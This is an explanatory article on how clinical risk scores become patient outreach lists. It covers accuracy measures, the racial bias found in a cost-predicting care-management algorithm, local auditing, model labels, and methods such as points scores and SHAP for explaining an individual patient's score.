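# Explaining risk scores to the staff who decide which patients to contact

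## How a risk score becomes a list of patients to call

Outreach is contact that a health service starts without the patient asking for it, such as a phone call, a text message, a home visit or the offer of a place on a support programme. Staff can rarely contact everyone who might benefit, so many hospitals, clinics and insurers now use an algorithm to make a first selection. The algorithm uses patient records to calculate a risk score for every patient, which is an estimate of how likely that person is to have a specified outcome within a specified time. Software then sorts or filters the patients by score to produce a contact list, and staff choose whom to try to reach from that list.

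The practice is widespread in the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The survey's definition includes traditional statistics as well as machine learning. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up rose from 78% to 87%, and the share using it in scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to systems.

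### From the record to the phone call

Risk scores are calculated from electronic health records, which include diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and past appointments, and often from insurance claims as well. Both sources are incomplete, and claims also arrive late, so a list may include people who have changed insurer or no longer need help. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016), a study of a large Massachusetts health network, adds that claims files often omit treatment for substance use or HIV, and that information on education, poverty and living situation is often missing too.

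Developers then choose a predicted outcome, such as next year's cost, an unplanned hospital admission, or a missed appointment. This choice matters because cost, for example, can be a biased measure of medical need. The algorithm learns to predict the chosen outcome from past patients whose outcomes are known. It then scores current patients, and software ranks them.

The length of the list depends mostly on how many patients staff can contact in a given period. Luo, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management*, put the cost of a case management programme, with its regular calls and help in arranging care, at more than $5,000 per patient per year. Such programmes typically enrol 1% to 3% of the patients they target. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) studied an English hospital trust in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how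 a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*. The trust set its boundaries between low, medium and high risk partly by checking how many high-risk patients would then appear on the screen, so whether a patient is labelled "high risk" can depend on staffing as much as on the patient.

Staff usually review the names before anyone calls. In the Massachusetts network, an algorithm selected 7,651 of 63,629 Medicare patients. Patients whom practices had reviewed the year before were removed, as were those who had died, moved or otherwise become ineligible. The remaining 3,779 names went to primary care practices, with the conditions, hospital use and scores that had triggered each selection. Doctors and their teams agreed that 86% of the patients they assessed were at high risk and referred 77% of those to a care programme, so about a third of the patients assessed were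 not referred. Referral rates ranged from 18% to 96% across practices, even after adjustment for the kinds of patients they had.

Part of the staff's review of the list is routine cleanup. In *Effect of Reminding Patients to Complete Fecal Immunochemical Testing*, clinic staff started with 3,462 adults who seemed overdue for bowel cancer screening and removed 740 because a letter had come back undelivered or the notes showed that the patient was up to date. An override is a staff decision to skip a patient who is on the recommended list or to add one who is not.

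Staff then have to reach the patients by phone. When schedulers at one hospital called 274 people whom a model had marked as likely to miss an MRI scan, only 158 answered, according to *From prediction to practice*. Researchers have studied this last step far less than the prediction. *Prediction without intervention*, a review of research on missed appointments, criticizes many studies for suggesting that their models could guide outreach without saying who would do it.

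### Five uses, and who makes the contact

Care management has the broadest aim. It serves people with complex needs, often several chronic illnesses, and the risk score usually predicts high costs or a hospital admission in the coming year. Typically, a care manager contacts the patient. Care managers are nurses, social workers or similar professionals who coordinate a patient's support. Some organisations spread the work more widely. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) describes a programme at UCLA Health that assigned different bands of risk to nurses, social workers, coordinators and front-desk staff to call.

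Follow-up after hospital discharge covers a shorter period, commonly 30 days. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, examined one such service in southern California. It combined a home health visit within two days, a case manager's call at seven days and a clinic appointment with a doctor or nurse practitioner at about the same time. The programme selected patients by their heart failure diagnosis rather than by a risk score, but staff in these roles would work from a ranked list where one exists.

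When the risk is a missed appointment, the callers are mostly non-clinical staff, such as schedulers, call staff, navigators and community health workers, who are not licensed to make clinical judgments. In the English trust they were medical secretaries, clinic coordinators and clerks. Their job was to ring patients, starting with high-risk groups, to confirm that they meant to come and to offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

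Overdue care means tests and treatments that should already have happened. Thompson, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *Implementing a successful patient navigation program for follow-up colonoscopy* that nearly half of patients with an abnormal stool test never complete the colonoscopy that should follow. They describe a group of community clinics in Washington State where patient navigators guided patients to the procedure by phone, trying to reach each one up to 18 times within 30 days. The navigators all spoke English and Spanish, and they came from customer service or from jobs that had taught them basic medical terms. A list of patients to call can start from a simple rule, such as an abnormal test with no colonoscopy on record, and a score can then narrow it. Because navigation is expensive, Coronado, Johnson and colleagues proposed in *Patient randomized trial of a targeted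 navigation program* that it be reserved for patients whom a model predicts are unlikely to have the colonoscopy without help.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses risk scores to help prevent suicide. Every month it runs the REACH VET model over the records of some six million patients and lists the 0.1% with the highest scores. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how a coordinator at each facility sees the names on a dashboard and informs the clinicians, who reconsider each patient's treatment and get in touch. By December 2018, staff were trying to contact 85.5% of the 6,624 people on the list and reaching 71% of those they tried, or about six in ten of everyone listed.

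### A clinic with 200 calls to make

Three measures describe how good a contact list is, and a hypothetical clinic can illustrate them. The clinic has 20,000 adult patients, of whom 1,000 will have an unplanned hospital admission within a year. Staff can call 200. An algorithm ranks all the patients by risk, and the clinic selects the top 200. Of those, 30% are among the 1,000 who will be admitted.

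| | Unplanned admission within a year | No unplanned admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the contact list | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not on the list | 940 | 18,860 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Precision at capacity is the share of patients on the list who go on to have the outcome, when the list is limited to the number staff can handle. Here it is 60 out of 200, or 30%. A random 200 would contain about 10 such patients, so the ranked list contains about six times as many. Most of the patients who get a call would still not have been admitted without it.

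Sensitivity is the share of all outcomes that occur in people on the list, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. It is low mainly because staff can make only 200 calls. Even a perfect algorithm could find only 200 of the 1,000 outcomes, so 800 of the 940 misses come from the shortage of staff and 140 from errors in the ranking.

Lengthening the list raises sensitivity and lowers precision. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues measured this effect on 617,841 discharges from Mayo Clinic hospitals (*Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, 2026). Of the 5% of discharges with the highest scores, 74.3% were followed by a readmission within 30 days. Precision fell to 57.2% for the top 10% and 43.1% for the top 20%. The paper's figures imply that the top 5% contained about 23% of all readmissions and the top 20% about 53%.

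Those precisions are high partly because readmission is common, following 16.3% of the discharges. High precision is much harder to achieve for rare outcomes. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, reconstructed the suicide model's scores for five months of 2018. Of the patients in the top 0.1%, 5.2% attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days; the corresponding monthly rate among all the veterans in the data was below 0.04%. Yet 85.5% of all attempts and deaths occurred among patients outside the top 0.1%. For deaths alone, precision was about 0.05%, and even a flawless model could not have reached 3%, because the list had some 6,300 people and there were only about 180 suicide deaths a month. Whether 5.2% is good enough depends on what is at stake and how much effort a call takes.

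Neither measure shows whether calling helps patients. Suppose that a call prevents one admission in five, the effect that Alkayali and colleagues assumed for illustration. The clinic's 200 calls would then prevent 12 admissions, or about one for every 17 patients called. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* uses the "number needed to call", which is one divided by the precision. For the clinic, that gives a more favourable figure of 3.3 calls per admission prevented, but only if calling a patient who would otherwise be admitted always prevents the admission. The same article assumes that a reminder call succeeds a third of the time.

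Calibration is how closely the scores match what happens. If the clinic's 200 patients have an average score of 30% and 60 of them go into hospital, the scores are well calibrated for that group. If the average score is 60% and the same 60 patients go into hospital, the scores are twice as high as they should be on average, but the ranking may be the same, and therefore the list too. This kind of poor calibration is harmless while capacity alone sets the cut-off, but not once a nurse believes the "60%" beside a patient's name or a manager decides to call everyone above a fixed score.

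An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for predicting missed appointments that more than 142 health care organisations use. At 12 community clinics in Texas, its average prediction was almost exactly right. But it overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones, and it underestimated missed appointments among Black patients as a group. It also ranked patients poorly. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who did not, it gave the higher score to the one who missed it 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

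### Why a contact list is not a bedside alert

Much of the research on explaining clinical algorithms concerns decisions about patients already under care, such as how to respond to an alarm that someone on the ward may be developing an infection. The clinician who gets that alarm can walk over, take the patient's temperature and ask how they feel. A caller working from a contact list has a name, a record and perhaps a line or two about why the patient is on the list. The caller may never have met the patient, who isn't expecting the call and may be well.

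Staff can put off a decision about a patient on a list more easily than one about a patient in a bed or a waiting room. In *Preliminary results of a feasibility study of the use of information technology*, software searched general practice records for patients who met the referral criteria for suspected bowel cancer. Some practices left their lists unreviewed for weeks or months despite reminders. One patient the software had identified died of bowel cancer several months later, before anyone had opened their notes. Routine systems for absent patients also have gaps. In the survey reported in *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening*, only 14.5% of practitioners said they would get an automatic alert about an overdue follow-up of an abnormal cervical screening result whether or not the patient had an upcoming visit.

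The largest difference concerns the people who are not on the list. A ward patient who sets off no alarm still sees a nurse several times a day. In the invented clinic, this process leaves 19,800 people unexamined, and staff cannot catch wrongly omitted patients because they review only the names on the list. Luo and colleagues describe a model that predicted cost. Even if case managers checked the whole top 10% by predicted risk and chose perfectly, they would still miss about half of the patients who turned out to be the costliest 1%. Overrides also tend to remove patients rather than add them, because staff can strike out a doubtful name in a moment but can add a missing one only if they think of that patient unprompted.

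### Explaining the tool and explaining the name

A tool-level explanation describes the whole algorithm: its purpose, the data behind it, the outcome it predicts, how accurate it is and where it fails. The clinic's 30% and 6% are part of this explanation. A patient-level explanation gives the reasons for one person's score or place on the list, such as two emergency visits since June and an uncollected repeat prescription. Two people with identical scores can need different help. Luo and colleagues mention a patient who is at high risk because the doctor's office is far away, and who would benefit from a lift.

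Different staff need different information about a risk score. A manager needs to know whether the organisation should use the tool at all, and details about one patient will not settle that. A doctor or care manager needs to decide whether to contact a particular patient. The reasons listed beside the patient's name bear directly on that decision, though a nurse who does not know that seven in ten people on the list were not going to be admitted to hospital may read too much into them. Someone else has usually made that decision before a scheduler or community health worker calls, so the caller needs to know what to say when the patient answers. A percentage does not help with that, and callers without clinical training should not raise some of the reasons behind it, such as a psychiatric diagnosis.

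## What managers need to know before they use the tool

In many health systems, a governance committee of clinicians, data specialists and administrators approves tools such as risk scores. The committee or a manager has to decide whether to use a score, which patients to score, how many staff to assign and when to stop using it. Each item in the tool-level explanation helps with one of these decisions.

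| What to learn | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, including the period it covers | Whether the score fits the purpose of the programme |
| Intended population | Which patients to score and which to leave out |
| Training data: whose records, from where and from when | Whether those patients are similar enough to the clinic's own to make a local test worthwhile |
| Local accuracy at the clinic's own capacity | Whether the list beats the present way of choosing patients, and how many staff to assign |
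| Accuracy by patient group | Whether to move the cut-off, correct the data or reject the tool |
| Known failures | Where staff need another way of finding patients |
| Update and monitoring plan | Who checks the tool, how often, and which result would make the clinic suspend it |
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | How much independent evidence to demand |

The predicted outcome should come first because a tool can pass most of the other checks and still predict the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from care management.

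### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for care management. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom see how such products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. They linked these to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

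The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider whether the patient would benefit.

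The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

However, Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The discrepancy arose because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the paper cites other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as mistrust and discrimination. If equally sick people cost different amounts, an accurate forecast of cost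 will understate the needs of whichever group gets less care.

To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table shows the makeup of each model's top 3% of patients.

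| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions captured about a quarter less of the total cost than the one that predicted cost, and its highest-risk group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. The choice between them depends on the programme's purpose, which a data scientist cannot decide alone. Even a manager who mainly wants to save money has a reason to avoid a model that predicts total cost. According to the study, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, and it increases some other spending, such as spending on primary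 care.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer changed what the algorithm predicted from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept its inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This shows that a developer can repair such a fault without inventing new statistical methods. Because the test used existing records, it does not show how many more Black patients joined a programme or whether their health improved.

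### Why the reasons beside each name would have looked sound

If the software had listed reasons next to every score, a doctor might have read "heart failure, two hospital stays, high spending last year". These reasons would all have been true, and they do raise expected cost. Race could not have appeared in the list because it was not an input.

Suppose two patients have the same three illnesses. One saw specialists and had an operation last year, while the other could not get time off work and saw nobody. The second patient gets the lower score, and a patient-level explanation correctly lists lower spending and fewer procedures as the reasons. A nurse could easily take that as a sign of better health. Someone can detect the fault only by comparing how ill different groups of patients with equal scores are, using a measure other than cost. The patients it harms most also fall below the cut-off,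 so nobody reads the explanations for their scores.

Doctors' careful review of one patient at a time did little to correct the list, although they had background information on their patients and were free to use their judgment. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because background information is not the same as a list of reasons for a score, and eligibility rules also affected who enrolled.

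### What later audits found

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* identifies checks that would have caught the fault in the 2019 case. Before launch, the health system could have used its claims data to compare the patients who would enter the programme with those in clinical need. The developer and the health system, under independent audit, could have examined what the predicted cost was measuring, and for which patients. The article also recommends regular reports on enrolment after launch, since a fair list can still lead to unequal enrolment when some groups are harder to contact, trust the service less or speak another language.

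Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, did an audit of this kind on a model that UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, built for its own outreach. The model estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit within 12 months. Care managers consider patients with a predicted risk of 60% or more, a cut-off the health system chose because staff time was limited. The audit covered 114,311 people.

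Its results show why a committee should choose a measure of fairness before it sees the figures. Among patients who went on to have an unplanned admission, the model had placed 51% of the Black patients above the cut-off but only 39% of the White patients, so by that measure it served Black patients better. Yet of the Black patients above the cut-off, 34% had an admission, compared with 20% of the White patients. Black patients were also more likely to be admitted than White patients with the same score, so a uniform cut-off required them to be at higher actual risk before anyone considered calling them. The same pattern held for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods compared with those in the healthiest.

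The audit also found that the percentages were far too high for everyone. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an admission or emergency visit, although fewer than one patient in ten has either in a year. Of the White patients with a predicted risk of 60% or more, 20% had an unplanned admission and 12% had an emergency visit, so at most 32% had either. Gupta and colleagues write that the model "underpredicted" risk for some groups, but they mean compared with White patients. Managers need to tell staff that a score of "60%" is a position on a scale, not a 60% chance of an admission or emergency visit.

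UC Davis kept its cut-off but changed how staff worked. For example, staff began calling at different times because patients had said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone. The paper concludes that the UC Davis approach made the programme fairer, but its figures measure the model's accuracy, not who received a call or benefited from one. The analysis also left out 21.6% of the records because of missing data, after a check found that these patients did not differ substantially from the rest. The paper's most useful claim for a smaller organisation is that a part-time statistical analyst can do such an audit, even for a model bought from a vendor.

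Agovi and colleagues tested a no-show score from Epic Systems, an electronic health record company, at 12 Texas clinics. They needed only the scores that the clinics' software had already produced and the record of who turned up, not the score's formula. Besides measuring accuracy, they asked when the tool would be worth using, which depends on how many unnecessary calls a clinic will accept. A threshold of 25% means accepting three unnecessary calls for each call to someone who would have missed the appointment. Using the score was modestly better than calling everyone or calling no one, but only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%.

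That small advantage also depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. When they used the developer's rules on which patients to include, the useful range moved to between 30% and 45%. When they used the definition of a missed appointment from the second version of the product, the advantage disappeared. A committee that approved the tool on the first set of figures would therefore need to test it again after a change like these, even one that might seem minor.

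Even a small organisation may have enough records to choose a better outcome for its tool to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible outcomes for racial bias. Its developers applied it to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that 1,024 records, divided equally between Black and White patients, were enough to identify the least biased of the three. The answer in that case was already known, and a programme with an unfamiliar fault would be a harder test. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking tools in use.

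### Testing the list and watching it afterwards

A vendor's accuracy figures describe other patients and often use a different cut-off. To test the tool locally, the clinic takes the tool's scores from a year or more ago, ranks patients by score, and sets the cut-off at the number its staff could have called. It then counts how many patients above and below the cut-off had the outcome. The clinic should test its present method of choosing patients, perhaps a simple rule or a doctor's referral, in the same way. If that method would have found 55 of the admissions in the invented clinic and the tool finds 60, the purchase is hard to justify.

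The scores must be the ones staff would have seen on the day, because a score calculated later may draw on claims that had not arrived by then. Cost forecasts need particular caution, since Luo and colleagues report that the average error in predicting one patient's cost is usually as large as the average cost.

Small numbers limit what a clinic can learn about patient groups. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients on the example clinic's list belong to one minority group. At 30% precision, we would expect about six of them to be admitted, but any number from two to ten would be unsurprising. The clinic would have to combine several years of lists, or pool its results with those of similar clinics, before it could tell whether a difference came from bias in the tool or from chance.

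The tool's accuracy is harder to monitor once staff start calling patients. If calls prevent 12 of the 60 admissions expected among patients on the list, precision appears to fall from 30% to 24% even though the tool is no worse. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use patients' later health to judge the scores. A clinic can avoid this problem by leaving a small random group of eligible patients to usual care, if staff and patients accept that, or by checking accuracy among people just below the cut-off whom nobody called. It should also record every override, because a cluster of skipped patients may be the earliest sign of a fault.

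### Risk is different from expected benefit

A risk score can accurately predict which patients are likely to have a bad outcome without showing whose outcome a call would change. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* makes the same distinction for care management programmes, which aim to select the patients who would benefit most from extra care but often use algorithms that predict spending. Health systems deal with this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues call identifying the patients who would benefit most a "challenging causal inference problem", because it requires estimating what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme.

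A rough calculation shows what the assumption leaves out:

expected benefit ≈ risk × chance of reaching the patient × relative reduction in risk that contact achieves

A list sorted by risk can rank a patient above someone who would benefit more from contact, as two invented patients show. The first has a 40% risk of an unplanned admission. Staff have a 30% chance of reaching him, and because his disease is advanced, contact would cut his risk by only a tenth. His expected benefit is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.012. The second has a 15% risk, an 80% chance of answering, and a problem with her medicines that a nurse can often sort out, so contact would cut her risk by a fifth. Her expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.024. Trying to contact 1,000 patients like her would prevent about 24 admissions, compared with about 12 for 1,000 patients like him.

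The three numbers differ in reliability. Risk comes from the algorithm, and a clinic can estimate the chance of reaching someone from its call logs. The reduction in risk is much harder to estimate, because it requires comparing people who were contacted with similar people who were not, ideally chosen at random. In this example, risk multiplied by the chance of contact is 0.12 for both patients, so the second patient's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that a call helps her twice as much. A manager who is offered a list ranked by benefit, such as the one a maternal-health programme in India uses, should ask how the reduction in risk was estimated.

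A strict ranking by expected benefit may also be unfair to people who work shifts, change phone numbers often or speak another language, because it would move them down the list for being harder to reach. But staff can improve the chance of reaching them. If evening calls or a home visit doubled the first patient's chance of being reached to 60%, his expected benefit would rise to 0.024, the same as hers. A low chance of contact may therefore be a reason to try another method before giving the place to someone else.

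The formula also treats all prevented outcomes as equally important and all attempts as equally expensive. That is reasonable within a list of missed appointments, but not when a manager compares a reminder service with suicide prevention.

### The one-page label and who reads it

A model card puts the tool-level explanation into a standard document. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a one-page version for clinicians called the "Model Facts" label. Their team at Duke University had worked on a model that predicted deaths in hospital so that doctors could discuss goals with patients and involve palliative care early. Someone then asked whether the model could also help decide who needed intensive care.

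An earlier model of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals sent them to intensive care and the treatment worked. If doctors had used the score to decide who needed that treatment, they might have withheld it from the patients it was saving. Managers could make the same mistake in outreach. Patients whom a care manager already supports may have low scores because of that support, and a manager who withdraws it because of the score could undo the benefit.

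The Model Facts label is based on product information for food and drugs. It gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, directions for use, and warnings. It also explains how the model calculates the score, how well it performed and on whom. The example in the article describes a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its warnings include instructions not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation and not to let it assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues want each site to have its own label with local results, and a committee to approve the model and its label, much as hospital committees oversee medicines.

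The paper also criticizes the most common measure of accuracy, how often a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, because it gives a clinician no guidance on what to do about an alert. A more useful label for the invented clinic's contact list would state that the tool ranks adults by their chance of an unplanned admission within a year, that about 60 of the top 200 will have one, and that 940 people not on the list will too. It could also warn staff never to use a low score to refuse help to someone who asks for it.

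This format had undergone little testing. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous evaluation and was not ready for immediate adoption. They contrasted it with "Drug Facts" boxes, short tables of a medicine's benefits and harms that researchers had tested in several randomised trials. Duke has since adopted the label for its own machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, and a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses monitors its sepsis tool.

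A federal rule, repealed with effect from 28 December 2026, made much longer cards common in the United States by requiring 31 items of information about predictive tools in certified record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the regulator justified the repeal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Some objectors replied that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Both claims can be true, because a nurse with 20 people to call has little use for a description of the training data, but a committee about to choose those 20 people for her needs one.

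*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* suggests some reasons clinicians might not read a card. The clinicians and AI specialists interviewed said that users may ignore or misunderstand information that is hard to find or full of developers' jargon. They wanted this information inside the software, supported by presentations and practice sessions. These were opinions about clinical decision support in general, and staff who work from contact lists may have other preferences.

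It is less clear how completely vendors fill in their cards, and a well-documented tool can still perform poorly. Epic's written brief on its no-show score defined the inputs and advised which appointments to exclude. Agovi and colleagues followed it but found that the score ranked patients only slightly better than chance. A committee should ask the vendor about any empty fields and check the claims in the completed ones.

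The entry on who paid for the tool can reveal a conflict of interest. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and the vendors' pay comes partly from the savings on treatment they deny. An outreach vendor could have a similar conflict if it earned a share of the savings from care management, because it would then have a reason to prefer patients who are expensive over patients who are ill.

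### Trade secrets and the buyer's right to test

Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy because a working algorithm is expensive to develop and a competitor who saw its formula could copy it. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* lists Epic, Amazon and Google among the large companies that opposed the draft US rule on compulsory disclosure. Hospitals, which buy these algorithms, have favored disclosure. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the government to keep the model-card requirement unchanged.

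A buyer can learn a great deal without the formula, so the two interests conflict less than this suggests. A local accuracy test needs dated scores, the version number, the definition of the predicted outcome and the rules on which patients to include. None of these would let a competitor rebuild the product. The hospital in the 2019 study could have discovered from its scores and health records alone that its Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

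Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause unless they know the training data, the predicted outcome and the method. In the case they studied, a few words were enough to explain the disparity, because the tool predicted "total medical costs next year", but the manufacturer had to help with the repair. A vendor can therefore make a reasonable case for withholding its code and the exact weight of each input, or for showing them only to an independent auditor who promises confidentiality. It has a very weak case for withholding the predicted outcome, the intended population or the results by patient group, because a buyer needs them to tell whether the tool suits its programme.

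Now that the federal requirement is gone, buyers have to get this information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every update. An outreach programme should add the right to keep past scores, test them against its own records and share the results with other buyers. It also needs notice before the vendor changes the predicted outcome or the inputs, with enough time to repeat the test before staff start calling from the new list.

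## How the reasons for one patient's score are worked out

A committee can approve a tool on its test results, but the care manager who opens the contact list wants to know why a particular patient is on it. The reasons shown depend heavily on the method that produced them. For example, an invented patient lives alone and has repeatedly visited the emergency department this year. Her risk score for an unplanned hospital admission within a year is 24%. The table shows how six methods might explain that score.

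| Method | How it works | What the care manager might see |
|---|---|---|
| Points score | Designers choose points in advance and staff can add them up | "Emergency visits 4, lives alone 2, total 6" |
| Feature attribution | Software divides her score among her data | "Emergency visits +14, lives alone +6" |
| Association rules | Software finds patterns common among past patients who had the outcome | "Many emergency visits and no clinic visit: check that she has a regular doctor" |
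| Typical patients | Software finds past patients whose records resemble hers | "Resembles patients who joined the programme after several calls" |
| What would change the score | Software alters her data and recalculates | "Without the emergency visits: 6%" |
| Written summary | A language model turns her record or her score into prose | A sentence or two about her situation |

### Scores that staff can read directly

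A points score needs no separate explanation. *Outreach score identifies care coordination needs* (Day, Lewis and colleagues) describes one that a team of nurses and analysts built for an accountable care organisation, a group of US health providers that shares responsibility for its patients' costs and care. The team wanted to know whom to call first, so the score ranks patients by present need rather than predicting an outcome. Patients receive points for emergency visits and hospital stays, chronic diseases, high-risk medicines, frailty, mental health problems and a few other characteristics. Hospital use in the past 45 days counts twice as much as use over the past year.

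The team then adjusts the total for where the patient lives. It divides 100 by the sum of the county's ten ratings for health and living conditions, multiplies the patient's points by the result, and divides by 10. For example, a patient with 300 points in a county whose ratings average 50 out of 100 would score 300 × (100 ÷ 500) ÷ 10 = 6.0, which counts as high risk. In a county whose ratings average 80, the same patient would score 3.75 and fall into the middle band. A care manager who can see this arithmetic can object to it, perhaps because the patient lives on a very poor street in a prosperous county.

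A score that staff can read is not necessarily accurate. Day and colleagues chose the weights by judgment, and their main result is that referrals to support services rose by 55% between 2020 and 2021, the first year of the score. They had no comparison group, and the pandemic had disrupted care in 2020. They also report that their score put 37.4% of patients in the low-risk band, compared with 95.3% for Medicare's risk score, but they applied the same cut-offs to both scores, which use different scales. Medicare's score is a patient's expected cost relative to the average, so a cut-off of 3 means three times the average cost, which few patients could be expected to exceed.

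A short rule list is just as easy to read. Staff might first call anyone with three emergency visits in six months, then anyone who left hospital in the past fortnight, then anyone who lives alone and takes ten medicines. They can see which rule applied to the patient. The weakness is that a patient with two emergency visits counts the same as a patient with none, because both fall below the threshold. Designers can fix this by adding rules, but the list soon becomes too long to follow.

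### Dividing a score among the data

Most machine learning models are too complicated to work through by hand, so developers often use feature attribution, which divides a score among the pieces of data that went into it. The best-known version is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of prediction models for surgical patients, found that 56 studies (29.5%) reported using some method of explanation, and 26 of those used SHAP.

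SHAP borrows from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s how to split a payout among players who had earned it together. As *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a paper on predicting an irregular heart rhythm, explains, each piece of data becomes a player and the prediction becomes the payout. In a model with n factors, factor i receives this credit:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

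S is any group of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in that group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. v(S) is the score when the software uses the patient's own values for the factors in S and comparison values for all the others, so the second bracket is the change in the score when factor i joins the group. The sum covers every group S, including the empty one.

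The invented patient's score depends on only two factors, repeated emergency visits and living alone. The model gives a risk of 4% to someone with neither factor, 14% to someone with only the first, 6% to someone with only the second and 24% to someone with both. The factors can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Points for emergency visits | Points for living alone |
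|---|---|---|
| Visits first | 14 − 4 = 10 | 24 − 14 = 10 |
| Living alone first | 24 − 6 = 18 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 14 | 6 |

The credits of 14 and 6 points add up to 20, the whole rise from 4% to 24%. This property is called efficiency. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists three others. Factors with identical effects receive equal credit, a factor with no effect receives none, and if two models are added together, each factor's credits from the two are added as well. Shapley's formula is the only one with all four properties, which is the main argument for using it.

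A fair division of credit may still not give a nurse the most useful information. In this example, living alone adds 2 points for someone who rarely needs emergency care and 10 for someone who often does, but the division averages these into a single 6, which hides the difference.

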